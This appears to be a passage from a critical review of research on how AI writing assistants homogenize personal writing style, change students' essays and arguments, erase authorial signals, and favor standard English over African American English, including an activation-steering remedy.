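| | Dashes | +325.7% | +1.12 |
| Register | Contractions | −31.4% | −0.48 |
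| | First-person pronouns | −8.6% | −0.57 |
| | Emotion words | +14.4% | +0.58 |

The rise in dashes looks enormous because so few of the original stories had any. About 26 percent of the originals contained a dash, compared with 72 percent of the rewrites. The rise in MTLD means that a story that originally went about 50 words before repeating too many words went about 75 after rewriting.

A large percentage change need not mean a large *d*. Contractions fell by almost a third, but the loss varied so much from story to story that *d* is only −0.48. The evenness of three-letter sequences rose by just 3 percent, but the stories had barely differed on it, so *d* is 1.37. Van Nuenen calculated *d* in two ways, dividing the average change by the spread of the changes for the register markers and by the spread of the texts for the rest. The average absolute *d* over all 13 markers was 0.60 for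 GPT-5.4, 1.29 for Claude and 1.45 for Gemini. Because these averages mix the two kinds of *d*, they are more useful for ranking the models than for judging how large the changes were.

Each of the 13 markers moved in the same direction for all three models. Asking for a rewrite had nearly the same average effect as asking for an improvement (1.16 compared with 1.11). The markers overlap, so these are not 13 separate confirmations. A model that replaced repeated everyday words with longer and more varied ones would probably move all seven markers in the first two groups at once. Van Nuenen also chose the markers in advance, leaving out candidates that seemed to have little to do with voice, so the agreement may not extend to other features. The models did differ in the number of sentences, which was not one of the 13 markers. GPT-5.4 and Gemini cut four or five sentences per story, while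 Claude added nine.

Other editing models do not follow the same pattern. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) had three large open models edit 1,000 human texts, including encyclopedia articles, research abstracts and Reddit posts, using 31 different requests. They analyzed 273,420 edited versions. Variety of vocabulary rose only slightly (*d* = 0.24). The share of content words fell, so the share of function words rose, the opposite of what van Nuenen found. GPT-OSS-120B also affected several features differently from the other two models. The two studies may disagree because they used different models, kinds of text or requests, and nobody has separated these effects. The shared direction van Nuenen found is therefore better evidence about how three commercial products edit informal stories than about AI editing in general.

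### How the stories changed

One writer ended an account of a breakup with "I'm so lost and hurt and I can't stop crying." GPT-5.4 changed this to "I feel so lost and hurt, and I cannot stop crying." It also expanded the other contractions, corrected a spelling error and split a long run-on into orderly sentences. Van Nuenen argues that the run-on had conveyed how overwhelmed the writer felt. The new version is easier to follow and would suit a letter asking a college to extend a deadline, but "cannot" sounds stiff in a message to a friend.

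Van Nuenen also counted five features that reflect how narrators relate to the events they describe. Phrases of hindsight, such as "looking back" and "I now realize," became more common (*d* = 0.49), as did abstract nouns such as *situation* and *realization* (0.58). Clauses with verbs of action or perception became less common (−0.31), as did phrases such as "I walked" and "I saw" (−0.29) and causal connectives such as "because" (−0.47). On average, the narrators spend less time recounting events and more time looking back on them, having already learned a lesson.

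These effects are moderate at most. Causal connectives are counted per sentence, so a model can halve the rate by splitting each sentence in two, even if it keeps every "because." That could account for part of the decline in Claude's rewrites, but not in those of GPT-5.4 and Gemini, which merged sentences. Removing a "because" may not remove the reasoning either, since "I was tired, so I left" gives the same cause as "I left because I was tired."

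A request to improve or rewrite a story invites changes, as does a request for "professional" text. None of the three requests was for proofreading alone, and no one revised the same stories by hand for comparison, as people have done in research on student essays.

Van Nuenen also did not measure dialect, and the markers can even shift in the wrong direction when a model standardizes it. African American English allows "she tired" where standard English requires "she is tired." A model that inserted *is* would be standardizing the dialect, but the added function word would register as a move away from the models' usual pattern.

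### Asking for the author's voice

Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average effect by 32 percent, from 1.11 to 0.76. The reduction for each of the three models was between 28 and 38 percent. Most markers still moved in the same direction as they did without that request.

The protection was uneven. The effects on emotion words and word length shrank by about 55 percent, and the average effect on contractions fell to roughly zero, but the effects on first-person pronouns and the share of function words shrank by only about 10 to 15 percent. MTLD still rose by 35 percent. The drop in action and perception clauses almost disappeared (from −0.31 to −0.01), and the rise in abstract nouns mostly disappeared, but the added hindsight and the loss of causal connectives largely remained.

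Van Nuenen concludes that users have more control over what a model adds than over what it removes, but the evidence is mixed. Emotion words fit the conclusion, since the models had been adding them and mostly stopped. Contractions don't fit, because the models had been removing them and they responded even better than emotion words. Varied vocabulary doesn't fit either, because the models had been adding it and it persisted. The average change in contractions was zero, but GPT-5.4 and Claude overcorrected and added a few, so Gemini must still have been removing some.

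Whether rewriting adds or removes contractions depends on the model and the source. Van Nuenen writes that contractions became slightly more common in the formal Hippocorpus recollections and less common in oral histories, and suggests that the models pull texts toward a common register from both sides. But the main text reports a small average loss for the recollections (−0.11). The gain appears in a supplementary table that covers only GPT-5.4. In that table, Reddit posts also gained contractions, although they already had the highest contraction rate of the three sources, so GPT-5.4 was not moving them toward the middle.

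Asking Claude to keep the author's voice unexpectedly made the stories more alike. Van Nuenen compared how much the stories varied on 58 features before and after rewriting. Under the ordinary request, Claude's rewrites varied less than the originals on 45 features. Under the voice request, they varied less on 55, and the stories' average distance from their common center fell by 16 percent instead of 9. GPT-5.4 and Gemini showed little such change. In one story, the narrator worries about a stranger online whose display name was "disgusting trash." Asked to keep the author's voice, Claude wrote "Something inside me shifted" and described a happiness that "settles over you softly." It seems to have treated *voice* as a request for more expressive prose. A user who wants fewer changes might do better to specify what should stay the same, for example by asking the model to keep every contraction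 and leave the sentence breaks alone, though van Nuenen did not test such a request.

### Tracing rewrites to their sources

If a rewrite keeps the original author's style, a program that compares only style should be able to match it to the original story. Van Nuenen tested this by reducing every story and every rewrite to a short list of numbers, such as average word length, how evenly the text uses sequences of two, three and four letters, and how many of those sequences occur only once. For each rewrite, the program picked the original with the nearest numbers out of all 300, and the match counted as correct if that was the true source. Random guessing would be correct 0.3 percent of the time.

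The program traced 43 of GPT-5.4's 300 rewrites (14.3 percent), but only five of Claude's (1.7 percent) and three of Gemini's (1.0 percent). When it used features based on words instead of letters, it traced 15.7, 2.3 and 0.3 percent, respectively.

These numbers overstate how alike the stories became, because a shift shared by all the rewrites is enough to make the program pick the wrong source, and van Nuenen found large shared shifts. Suppose three stories average 3.9, 4.2 and 4.5 letters per word, and a model adds 0.3 to each. The rewrite of the first story now has the same average as the second original, so the program would match it to the wrong source, although the stories still differ from one another as much as before. The stories did lose some variety, but the loss was modest under the ordinary request. Subtracting the average shift before matching would show how much of each writer's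 style survived.

A reader could also match each rewrite to its original story in seconds by its content. The rewrites scored between 0.84 and 0.90 for semantic similarity to their sources, compared with 0.22 for random pairs.

Another study provides better evidence that rewriting makes texts more alike. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research papers written before ChatGPT's release. The variance of a combined score for writing complexity fell by 21 to 50 percent, depending on the dataset and model. Vocabulary can become more varied within each text while the differences between texts shrink, because the models add the same kind of variety to every text.

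Van Nuenen also measured how easily GPT-2, an early language model, could predict the texts. All three models' rewrites were more predictable than the originals, which van Nuenen takes as further support for normalization. But the models ranked in the reverse order of the other results. GPT-5.4, which changed the style markers least and left the most traceable rewrites, made the stories 23 percent more predictable, while Gemini made them only 4.5 percent more predictable. Predictability therefore measures something different from the changes in the 13 markers.

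### The idiolect erasure rate

Matching one rewrite to one story is a weak test of whether a person's writing remains recognizable, since recognition normally rests on having read a good deal of it. Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, gave a program many texts by each author to learn from. They then asked it to name the author of new texts, once in their original form and once after an assistant had rewritten them. Their idiolect erasure rate is the drop in accuracy, in percentage points:

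idiolect erasure rate = accuracy on the originals − accuracy on the rewrites

On personal blogs, for instance, one program named the right author for 163 of 200 original posts (81.5 percent) and for 30 of the rewritten ones (15 percent), so the rate is 81.5 − 15 = 66.5 points. Unlike the identity erasure rate for Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English, this rate doesn't use a list of dialect expressions, so it can be just as high for writers of standard English.

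Malik and Awan used three collections that predate modern chatbots: blog posts by 50 authors, emails by 20 employees of the energy company Enron, and Reuters news articles by 25 journalists. Their two main programs were one that counts short sequences of letters and words, and LUAR, a neural network trained to give similar representations to texts by the same author. LUAR averages each author's known texts into a profile and assigns a new text to the nearest profile. To check that LUAR responds to style, they shuffled the words in the texts. Its accuracy dropped from 71 percent to 20.5 percent, while the accuracy of a program built to represent meaning barely changed.

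The main rewriter was Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small open model. When it rewrote texts for clarity and professionalism, LUAR's accuracy fell by 66.5 points on blogs and 52.5 on emails, but by only 1 on news. The letter-and-word program's accuracy fell by 38.5, 28.7 and 10 points on the same three kinds of text. Larger commercial models lowered LUAR's accuracy about as much as the small one did. GPT-4o-mini lowered it by 58.5 points on blogs and 53.8 on emails, and Gemini Flash lowered it by 60.5 and 52.5.

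The news result comes from topic. Each Reuters journalist covered a particular beat, so they could be identified by subject whatever the wording. LUAR therefore does not measure style alone, despite the shuffling check, and a high score after rewriting can't prove that an idiolect has survived.

Lighter editing had a smaller effect. When the model was asked to fix only grammar and spelling, the letter-and-word program lost just 5 points on blogs. LUAR lost 15 points on the same collection after editing by a conventional grammar corrector, which does not generate new text. Even plain correction removes some of what distinguishes a writer, because regular mistakes are part of a writer's habits, though a person may want those mistakes gone. When the researchers asked Qwen to improve the writing but keep the author's voice, the letter-and-word program recovered some of its accuracy, but most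 of LUAR's loss remained.

With eight original posts to judge from, LUAR identified all 20 bloggers. With rewritten posts, its accuracy leveled off at about half as it read more of them. That is still far above the 5 percent expected from guessing, so it is too strong to say that rewriting erased these writers' styles. LUAR had also built its profiles only from unassisted writing. Someone who learned a colleague's style from assisted emails might recognize the next one quite well, through whatever habits the assistant leaves alone.

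Malik and Awan note that their measure concerns whether computers, not people, can recognize a writer. Friends recognize a message by what it mentions, and the loss of style that bothers a blogger would help a whistleblower stay anonymous. Writers may not notice the loss. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to edit an OpenAI model's drafts of texts such as wedding vows and apology letters until the text sounded like them. By LUAR's measure, the finished texts were still closer to the model's style than to the participants' own. Yet the participants rated them as representing their personal style as well as texts they had written alone, and 58 of the 81 said they would rather work this way in future. Their ratings correlated only weakly (0.24) with LUAR's scores. Either people miss changes in their own style that LUAR detects, or LUAR detects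 things they don't consider part of their style. The participants started from a model's draft, so people who have their own finished writing altered may be less forgiving.

### Newer models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since March 2026, and a model's style can change quickly. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) counted 14 kinds of word and punctuation changes in research abstracts rewritten by two versions of a model. Some changes appeared in only one version, while others, such as using *show* less often, were about equally common in both.

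Contraction use seems to vary especially widely between models. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) measured it in text that models wrote from scratch about health misinformation. Claude Haiku 4.5 used about 30,600 contractions per million words, compared with 2,550 for a 2024 version of Claude Haiku and 1,085 for GPT-4o. A model that uses many contractions in its own prose may well leave a writer's "can't" alone, though that test did not involve rewriting.

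Varied vocabulary and frequent dashes look more durable. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) gave 18 models 112 everyday writing tasks, such as emails and social media posts. Every model scored higher on MTLD, a measure of vocabulary variety, than the human writing chosen for comparison. The models averaged between 1.5 and 16.5 em dashes per 1,000 words, while the human texts had almost none. The researchers caution that the age of the human texts and the typography of the time may explain part of the gap in dashes. The tasks involved drafting rather than editing, so the results show the models' own tendencies but not how they change someone else's writing.

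*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, November 2026) tested a newer rewriter. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was asked to disguise authors' styles while keeping the content. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, one of the latest models, then tried to name each author from a single text, with no list of candidates. The rewriting lowered its success rate from 16.8 to 10.4 percent on Reddit comments and from about 41 to 15 percent on unpublished peer reviews. It could still attribute most short stories by authors it said it knew very well, naming the right author for 32 of 34 before the rewriting and 27.5 afterward, averaged over two rewrites.

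Even a deliberate attempt to remove style left many authors identifiable, because a capable reader also uses the subject matter. This mostly affects people who have published a lot, since Opus 5.5 named the author of fewer than 2 percent of texts by writers it labeled completely unknown to it. For everyone else, the nearest evidence is LUAR's, where a routine request for more professional wording was enough to stop a program from identifying most bloggers, even with dozens of their posts to compare.

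## Student essays revised by their authors and by models

Van Nuenen had no human revisions to compare with the models' rewrites. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) includes them because it uses essays that students had already revised themselves.

Kashefi, Afrin and colleagues (2022) collected the essays for *ArgRewrite V.2* from 86 people at two universities in Pittsburgh. Most were students, and 69 were native speakers of English. Everyone read the same article about self-driving cars and wrote an opinion piece for a local newspaper, arguing for or against them. A few days later, an expert emailed each writer two or three strengths and as many weaknesses of the draft, and the writer revised it at home in about an hour. The average essay grew from 516 words to 568. Abdulhai and colleagues date the essays to 2021, although one student refers to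 a fatal Uber crash from 2018 as recent; either date is before ChatGPT existed.

The researchers gave the same first drafts and expert comments to three small commercial models: OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku. Three of their five requests were for edits: a general revision, a "minimal" edit and a grammar correction. The other two were for new text, either expanding the essay or continuing it from its first paragraph, so large changes are expected there.

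### Counting the changed words

One comparison ignores word order and looks only at which words a draft contains and how often. Each draft becomes a list of shares, in which a word that makes up 2 percent of the text has a share of 0.02. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart two such lists are. If a word has share *p* in the first draft and *q* in the second, and *m* is the average of the two, then

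divergence = ½ × sum of *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ × sum of *q* log₂(*q*/*m*)

If "driving cars is cool" becomes "driving cars is enjoyable," each word has a share of ¼ in its sentence. The three unchanged words add nothing, because *p*, *q* and *m* are all ¼ and the logarithm of 1 is 0. For *cool*, *p* is ¼ and *m* is ⅛, so it adds ¼ × log₂ 2 = ¼ to the first sum. *Enjoyable* adds ¼ to the second. The divergence is half the first sum plus half the second, or 0.25, on a scale from 0 for identical texts to 1 for texts with no words in common.

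The paper's charts label the results "distance," which usually means the square root of the divergence. The example would score 0.5 on that scale, so a score near 0.5 does not necessarily mean that half the words are new. The scores are more useful for comparing editors than for estimating how many words each one replaced.

| Change from the first draft | Authors | Models, general revision | Models, "minimal" edit |
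|---|---|---|---|
| Word distance | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.476 for Claude, the mildest | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Pronouns | under 5% | −40 to −60% | −31 to −56% |
| Adjectives | under 5% | +57 to +90% | +40 to +87% |

In a general revision, GPT-5-mini's revisions scored nearly three times as high on word distance as the students' own. All three models also used more emotional language, increasing positive words by 37 to 54 percent and negative words by 24 to 38 percent, while the students again changed either by less than 5 percent. The models' revisions had fewer pronouns and more adjectives, so they read less like one person's opinion and more like a report.

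The last column of the table shows how models rewrite an essay, and provides no evidence about how they respond to a request for minimal edits. Abdulhai and colleagues describe the "minimal" request as one for necessary corrections only, but the prompt printed in their appendix is "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count," which restricts only the length. All three models responded with new versions, changing more words than Claude did in a general revision.

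The request to revise for grammar is a better test of light editing. The researchers measured how much an essay's content changed by comparing its numerical representations before and after revision. By this measure, Gemini and GPT-5-mini changed the essays less than a quarter as much when correcting grammar as when making "minimal" edits. Much of the remaining change probably came from the experts' comments. When a second program produced the representations, grammar correction shifted the essays by an average of 0.012 for Gemini and 0.013 for GPT-5-mini without the comments, and 0.033 and 0.042 with them.

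This makes sense, because the experts commented on more than grammar. One told a writer that the essay's ideas came in an inconsistent order, which correcting grammar alone would not fix. In an essay about distracted drivers, GPT-5-mini's grammar correction added several reasons why people distrust self-driving cars. The student's second draft also added a passage on people's fears, so both revisions probably reflect the expert's advice.

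Abdulhai and colleagues also plotted the representations as points on a chart and drew an arrow from each first draft to its revision. The students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions. In a general revision, the models' arrows were longer and nearly all pointed the same way, toward an area of the chart that contained no student essays. The researchers interpret this as a shift in meaning, but some of the shared movement may come from the formal wording that all three models tend to use.

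### Edits that changed the argument

One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Asked to correct the grammar, Claude reversed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion, so the paragraph now contradicts itself. It also removed the "perhaps." An expert is unlikely to have asked for this, and a student checking the result for spelling and commas could easily miss it.

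Models also changed facts. Another essay opens with an accident in which friends of the writer's roommate were injured when they swerved into a tree on a slippery road. The writer says that tiredness, distraction and alcohol affect drivers in general, but does not blame the friends. GPT-5-mini's general revision made the road icy and attributed the accident partly to "impaired driving judgment." When asked to expand the essay, the model described the drive as if the writer had been in the car.

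The writer's own revision left that story exactly as it was but changed the argument. In the first draft, the writer weighed both sides and ended by expressing wariness of self-driving cars. In the second, the writer declared early on that society should not popularize the cars, and added that they would destroy jobs. GPT-5-mini's general revision instead ended by supporting continued development, though it kept the writer's refusal to buy such a car. Revising by hand can evidently change an argument as much as a model does. However, this writer chose the new position, while someone who accepts a model's version may not notice that the position has changed.

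Abdulhai and colleagues write that models frequently changed students' conclusions, but they give selected examples and no count. They also did not have teachers or other readers grade the revisions, so the larger changes may have made some essays better. The students' own second drafts still contained mistakes, such as "the number of fatalities due to accidents are also increasing" in one and "I don' think" in another. The models' versions had neither mistake. Kashefi and colleagues note that inexperienced writers tend to change wording and leave the ideas and organization alone. Some of the students may have changed little because they had only an hour or did not know what else to do, and they might have welcomed more help.

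### An experiment with 100 writers

The same researchers also asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write alone and let the other 55 use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. They classed 27 of the 55 as heavy users and 28 as light users. The light users reported that the model had written less than 40 percent of their text, and their chat records supported this. Twelve of them refused to have the model write any of the essay.

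Heavy users rated their essays as less creative, and much less in their own voice, than people who wrote alone rated theirs. The effect sizes, calculated from the reported test results, are about 0.5 for creativity and 1.4 for voice. Yet heavy users were about as satisfied with their essays as the people who wrote alone. They also reported about as much struggle in writing them, so the model did not seem to make the task feel easier. Light users answered much like people who had no model.

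The researchers assigned access to the model at random, but participants decided how heavily to use it. People who disliked writing, or who cared little about an essay that earned them eight dollars, may have been more likely to hand the work over, and might have felt less attached to their essays anyway. Abdulhai and colleagues lost the benefit of random assignment by comparing the heavy users with the people who wrote alone, rather than all 55 people who had access with all 45 who did not. The result for voice also follows partly from the definition of a heavy user, someone for whom the model wrote a large share of the text. More surprisingly, these people were no less satisfied, perhaps because they thought voice unimportant in an essay for strangers. They might have felt differently about a letter to a friend.

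Heavy users' essays were also more likely to take no side. GPT-4o classified each essay as arguing that money leads to happiness, arguing that it does not, or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9 percent higher among heavy users than among people who wrote alone. This is a relative increase, so if 30 of every 100 essays written alone were neutral, about 51 of every 100 by heavy users would be.

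The researchers conclude that the heavy users' essays did not convey what those users really thought, but the researchers had not asked anyone's opinion about money beforehand. In one of the neutral essays they reprint, the neutrality came from the user, who told the model to argue that people need money for basic needs but that money alone cannot bring true happiness. Other users may have begun with a firm view and lost it while writing, or used the model more because they had no firm view. The study's data cannot distinguish these explanations.

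Light users did not always keep their own wording either. One pasted in a draft and asked for advice. The draft asked "is that truly factual?" about the saying that money can't buy happiness. The model suggested "how accurate is this statement?", and the user put that in the finished essay, along with the whole sentence that followed it. By the researchers' definition, this person had barely used the model to generate text, and many people would call this ordinary editing.

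### Restoring a style by hand

People who start from a model's text can try to edit their own style back in. Baumler and colleagues studied this with 81 participants, who each chose six kinds of personal writing from a list of eight, including thank-you letters, apologies and eulogies, and wrote notes for each one. They wrote two of the six texts, picked at random, alone. For the other four, OpenAI's o4-mini turned the notes into a draft of about 150 words, and the participant spent at least two minutes making it sound like them. Participants were mostly happy with the results.

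The researchers measured style with LUAR, the program that Malik and Awan used to identify bloggers. On the texts where style mattered most to participants, the model's drafts averaged about 0.51 for similarity to the participant's own unassisted writing and 0.73 for similarity to other text by the model. After editing, the scores were about 0.56 and 0.69, which narrowed the gap from 0.22 to 0.13. The edited texts moved more toward each person's own style than toward other people's, so participants did more than make the text sound more human in a generic way.

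The participants' edits show which features of the text they noticed. Finished texts had five times as many contractions as the drafts. Some participants switched to British spelling, and others swapped single words, such as "help" for "assistance." Participants removed only 23 percent of the em dashes, although many people now associate these with AI. They nearly always kept words such as *guiding* and *understanding*, which the model used far more often than they did.

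Even mistakes helped restore one participant's style. This person, who never put a space after a comma when writing alone, added two sentences to a draft, again leaving out the spaces and making a typo. The draft's similarity to the participant's own writing rose from 0.57 to 0.80, then fell to 0.70 when the researchers corrected the mistakes.

These figures may be too low or too high. LUAR learned each person's style from only two short texts, written for different occasions from the edited ones, so it may have missed habits that participants did restore. The letters were also invented, and people might take more care over an apology they were going to send. But the researchers left out anyone who never edited a draft, so the results describe people willing to make some effort. These participants found editing a draft slightly less demanding than writing alone, with effect sizes between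 0.26 and 0.28. The 20 who would rather write alone in future were more concerned about originality than the others, but both groups gave style about the same importance.

Baumler and colleagues predicted that people from marginalized groups who wanted their background to show would have more to restore. They compared 10 non-Hispanic White participants with 23 Hispanic or non-White participants who wanted their race or ethnicity to come across. According to one program for comparing styles, the model's drafts were closer to the White participants' own writing, with a large effect size of 1.08. A second program, LUAR, gave the opposite result, with an effect size of 0.54. With so few participants and conflicting results, the study cannot show which group had more to restore.

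When editing, one participant inserted words from a traditional Church of England eulogy, and others added religious language to letters of condolence. Some non-White participants wanted readers to recognize their race or ethnicity, while others wanted to mask it. The non-Hispanic White participants were neutral. A draft that gives no hint of the writer's background needs more editing by people who want it to show than by those who would rather hide it.

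## Language models' preference for standard over African American English

A language model builds its drafts and suggestions from words it rates as probable, so researchers can look for a leaning toward standard English in those probabilities. They have done this most thoroughly for African American English (AAE). *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters, all trained to follow instructions. After the words "But I ain't doing no dishes," five of the six gave a higher probability to "I'm going to stay in my room" than to "Imma stay in my room." An autocomplete feature built on such a model would tend to suggest standard English to people writing AAE, even if nobody designed it to.

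### Tweets in three versions

The researchers started with a public collection of tweets by people who were probably African American, judging by their location and social networks. They kept tweets of at least ten words and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash translate each one into standard English, then back into African American English (AAE). For example, "I was finna call you later" becomes "I was going to call you later." After dropping 16 failures, ten of them blocked by the translator's safety filter, they had 17,479 sets, each containing the original tweet, a standard version and a second AAE version.

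Three native AAE speakers on the research team checked 2,000 of these sets. The paper's abstract reports 91.3 percent "semantic agreement," which is how often all three gave the same answer when asked whether the translation kept the tweet's meaning, not how often the translation kept it.

The researchers first asked each model to label each version of a tweet as positive, negative or neutral. The label could differ between the original and the standard version because of the dialect or because of a translation error. To reduce the effect of translation errors, they kept only tweets that got the same label in both AAE versions and whose second AAE version the native speakers had found natural. Their consistency score is the share of these tweets that also got that label in standard English.

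The scores ran from 0.525 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.866 for Gemma 3, so between 13 and 48 percent of the tweets that passed the filter changed label with the dialect. The lowest scores are weak evidence about dialect, because the paper's figures imply that Llama and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 gave the same label to the two AAE versions only about half the time, no more often than they did to the AAE and standard English versions. These models seem to change their labels after almost any rewording. The other four models provide better evidence, because their labels changed for 3 to 9 percent of tweets between the two AAE versions and for 15 to 22 percent between AAE and standard English.

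Some of that difference may still come from the translator softening the tweets. The researchers checked the corpus with a separate sentiment program, which classed 3,392 of the original tweets and 4,440 of the standard versions as positive. Either the translations are more positive, or the program rates AAE as more negative than it is.

### Which words a model expects

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a model to predict. If the model gives every successive word a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, and a lower number means a more predictable text. The researchers split each tweet in two and measured the perplexity of the second half given the first, for all four combinations of standard English and AAE. In all six models, the standard continuation had lower perplexity than the AAE one after both standard and AAE openings.

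The paper also combines the four probabilities into a single bias score. It uses their logarithms, so that very small numbers become manageable:

standard match = log P(standard ending | standard opening) − log P(AAE ending | standard opening)

AAE match = log P(AAE ending | AAE opening) − log P(standard ending | AAE opening)

bias = standard match − AAE match, averaged over all tweets

Suppose a model gives the standard ending a log-probability of −20 and the AAE ending −32 after a standard opening. The standard match is −20 − (−32) = 12. After the AAE opening, the model gives the AAE ending −24 and the standard ending −21, so the AAE match is −24 − (−21) = −3. The bias is 12 − (−3) = 15. A model that favored the matching dialect equally strongly in both cases would score 0.

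All six models had positive scores, from about 35 for Llama to 89 for Gemma. The researchers treat this as their main evidence that models expect standard English even after AAE, but a positive score alone does not show this. A model with a standard match of 18 and an AAE match of 3 would also have a positive score, 15, even though it favors AAE after AAE. The perplexity comparison supports the claim more directly.

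Both measures also respond to things other than dialect. One tweet begins "My Fone Kno Me So Well," and Mistral Small favored an ending with "it will hang up" over the writer's "it Would Hang Upp." The writer's ending has unusual capitals and spellings but almost no AAE grammar. Models give rare spellings a low probability in any dialect, and a writer who could have typed *gon*, *gone* or *gonna* is harder to predict than one who always types *going to*. Even a model with perfect knowledge of AAE would therefore often give any particular AAE ending a lower probability. The tweets also date mostly from 2013, according to *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026), and spelling fashions on social media have changed since then.

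Another problem is that people wrote the AAE endings and a language model wrote the standard ones. Van Nuenen found that commercial models' rewrites of personal stories were more predictable to GPT-2 than the originals, although the experiment did not test dialect. Some of the perplexity gap may therefore exist because a model wrote the standard endings. The researchers could have checked this with the second AAE version, which a model also wrote, but they used it only in the sentiment test.

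### Choosing between two endings

The researchers also showed each model an opening with two endings, one in standard English and one in AAE, and asked it to pick the one that followed best. The table shows how often each model picked the AAE ending after an AAE opening. The last two columns show results from a later experiment on 2,000 of the tweets, before and after an attempt to repair the models.

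| Model | Whole corpus | Later test, unrepaired | Later test, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 63.4% | 42.9% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 50.5% | 43.8% | 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.6% | 41.3% | 65.4% |
| Mistral Small | 43.4% | 29.5% | 50.1% |
| Phi-4 | 40.1% | 39.3% | 58.3% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 30.4% | 32.6% | 56.9% |

Across the whole corpus, Phi-4 picked the standard ending 59.9 percent of the time after an AAE opening, and three other models also picked it more often than not. Gemma picked the AAE ending more often. The distilled DeepSeek model split its choices evenly after both kinds of opening, so it was not matching its endings to the dialect of the opening.

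Gemma was no longer an exception in the later test, where it picked the AAE ending only 42.9 percent of the time. The paper attributes the difference to the use of different tweets in the two experiments, but a 20-point gap is far too large to be chance when both sets come from one corpus. Something else in the procedure must have changed, and the paper does not identify it.

The results also depend heavily on where the researchers cut the tweets. They normally cut at a shift in meaning. When they cut at the midpoint or at random instead, the models matched the dialect much more often, and Phi-4's choice of the AAE ending rose from 40.1 to 60.1 percent. With one of these cuts, all six models picked the AAE ending more often than not. The researchers argue that this is an artifact. The matching ending is the second half of the same sentence and always joins smoothly, while the other comes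 from a parallel sentence and may repeat or skip a word at the join. A model would then avoid the standard ending because it is ungrammatical there. This explanation is plausible, but the reported percentages still depend on a technical choice. Changing the question mattered less. When the researchers asked for the most stylistically consistent ending instead of the best one, Phi-4 still picked the standard ending 62.7 percent of the time.

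### Double negation

To find out which features of AAE go with the largest bias, the researchers sorted the tweets by grammatical markers. They grouped the markers into auxiliary forms such as "we was," aspect markers such as the habitual *be*, words that come before the verb, as in "she done finished," and sentence patterns. The sentence patterns, largely double negation such as "ain't nobody" or "can't nobody," had the highest bias score in all six models.

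The paper does not explain why, though other work suggests reasons. Many forms of AAE replace one expression with a rarer one, such as *finna* for *going to*. Double negation adds a word that the grammar of edited English almost never allows, and a model trained mostly on edited English may read that word as reversing the meaning. Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *One Language, Many Gaps*, found signs of this in models' mistakes on logic problems written in AAE. A model could read a phrase such as "He don't take no breaks," which means that he takes none, as saying that he does take breaks.

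Models themselves also use double negation less often than AAE speakers do. Dunlap and McCoy compared 272 transcribed interviews with AAE speakers against interviews that three models generated while playing African American speakers from the same cities. The real speakers used double negation in about 515 of every 10,000 sentences. Llama 3 used it in 231, Gemma 2 in 188 and GPT-4o mini in 23. The request did not ask for AAE, which may account for part of the difference. But Llama and Gemma used *ain't* two to three times as often as the speakers did, so they were clearly attempting a dialect but using its features at the wrong rates.

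Length may also partly explain the ranking of triggers. The bias score sums log-probabilities over a whole ending, so a longer ending can produce a larger score even if each word contributes the same amount, and the paper does not report whether tweets with double negation are longer. Double negation also occurs in other dialects of English, so a model that assigns it low probability would do so for speakers of those dialects too.

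### Changing the model's internal state

The researchers' fix is activation steering, which alters a model's calculations while it runs and needs no further training. A model represents each word of its input as a long list of numbers and updates that list through dozens of layers. If the model handles AAE and standard English differently, the lists for the two versions of a tweet should differ in a consistent way.

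For 7,000 pairs of tweet openings, the researchers subtracted the list for the standard version from the list for the AAE version and averaged the results. They then scaled the average to a length of 1 to get a direction pointing from standard English toward AAE. For example, if the lists had only two numbers, an average difference of (3, 4) would have a length of 5, so the direction would be (0.6, 0.8). Steering a state of (1, 2) with a strength of 0.5 would add half of that direction, giving (1.3, 2.4).

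To decide which layers to steer, they scrambled the numbers for the words that carried AAE features, then restored the correct numbers one layer at a time. In each model, they chose the four layers where this did most to bring back the AAE ending, gave more weight to the more influential ones, and tuned the steering strength on separate tweets.

Steering raised the share of AAE endings after AAE openings by 18 to 24 points, to between 50 and 66 percent. After standard openings, the share of standard endings changed by no more than three points. Scores on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic rose or fell by at most 2.5 points. Phi-3 showed the largest side effect, a 19 percent rise in perplexity on standard text.

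Steering also did better than light retraining, which raised the share of AAE endings by 6 to 12 points, and better than prompting. But the plain instruction was a weak test of prompting, because it told the models to treat AAE and standard English as equivalent and to judge by meaning instead of wording, without asking them to match the writer's dialect. Showing the models four examples with matching endings worked better, with gains of 5 to 10 points. The paper does not report results for a simple request to continue in the writer's own dialect, which is what a user might type.

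The three native speakers on the team also compared the original and steered models' free continuations of 200 AAE openings, without knowing which model wrote which. They judged the steered continuation a better match for the dialect in 73 percent of cases and the original in 9.8 percent, and called the rest ties. They also found the steered continuation more natural in 63.3 percent of cases and the original in 10.6 percent. Outside judges would have been more convincing, although the blind comparison limits favoritism.

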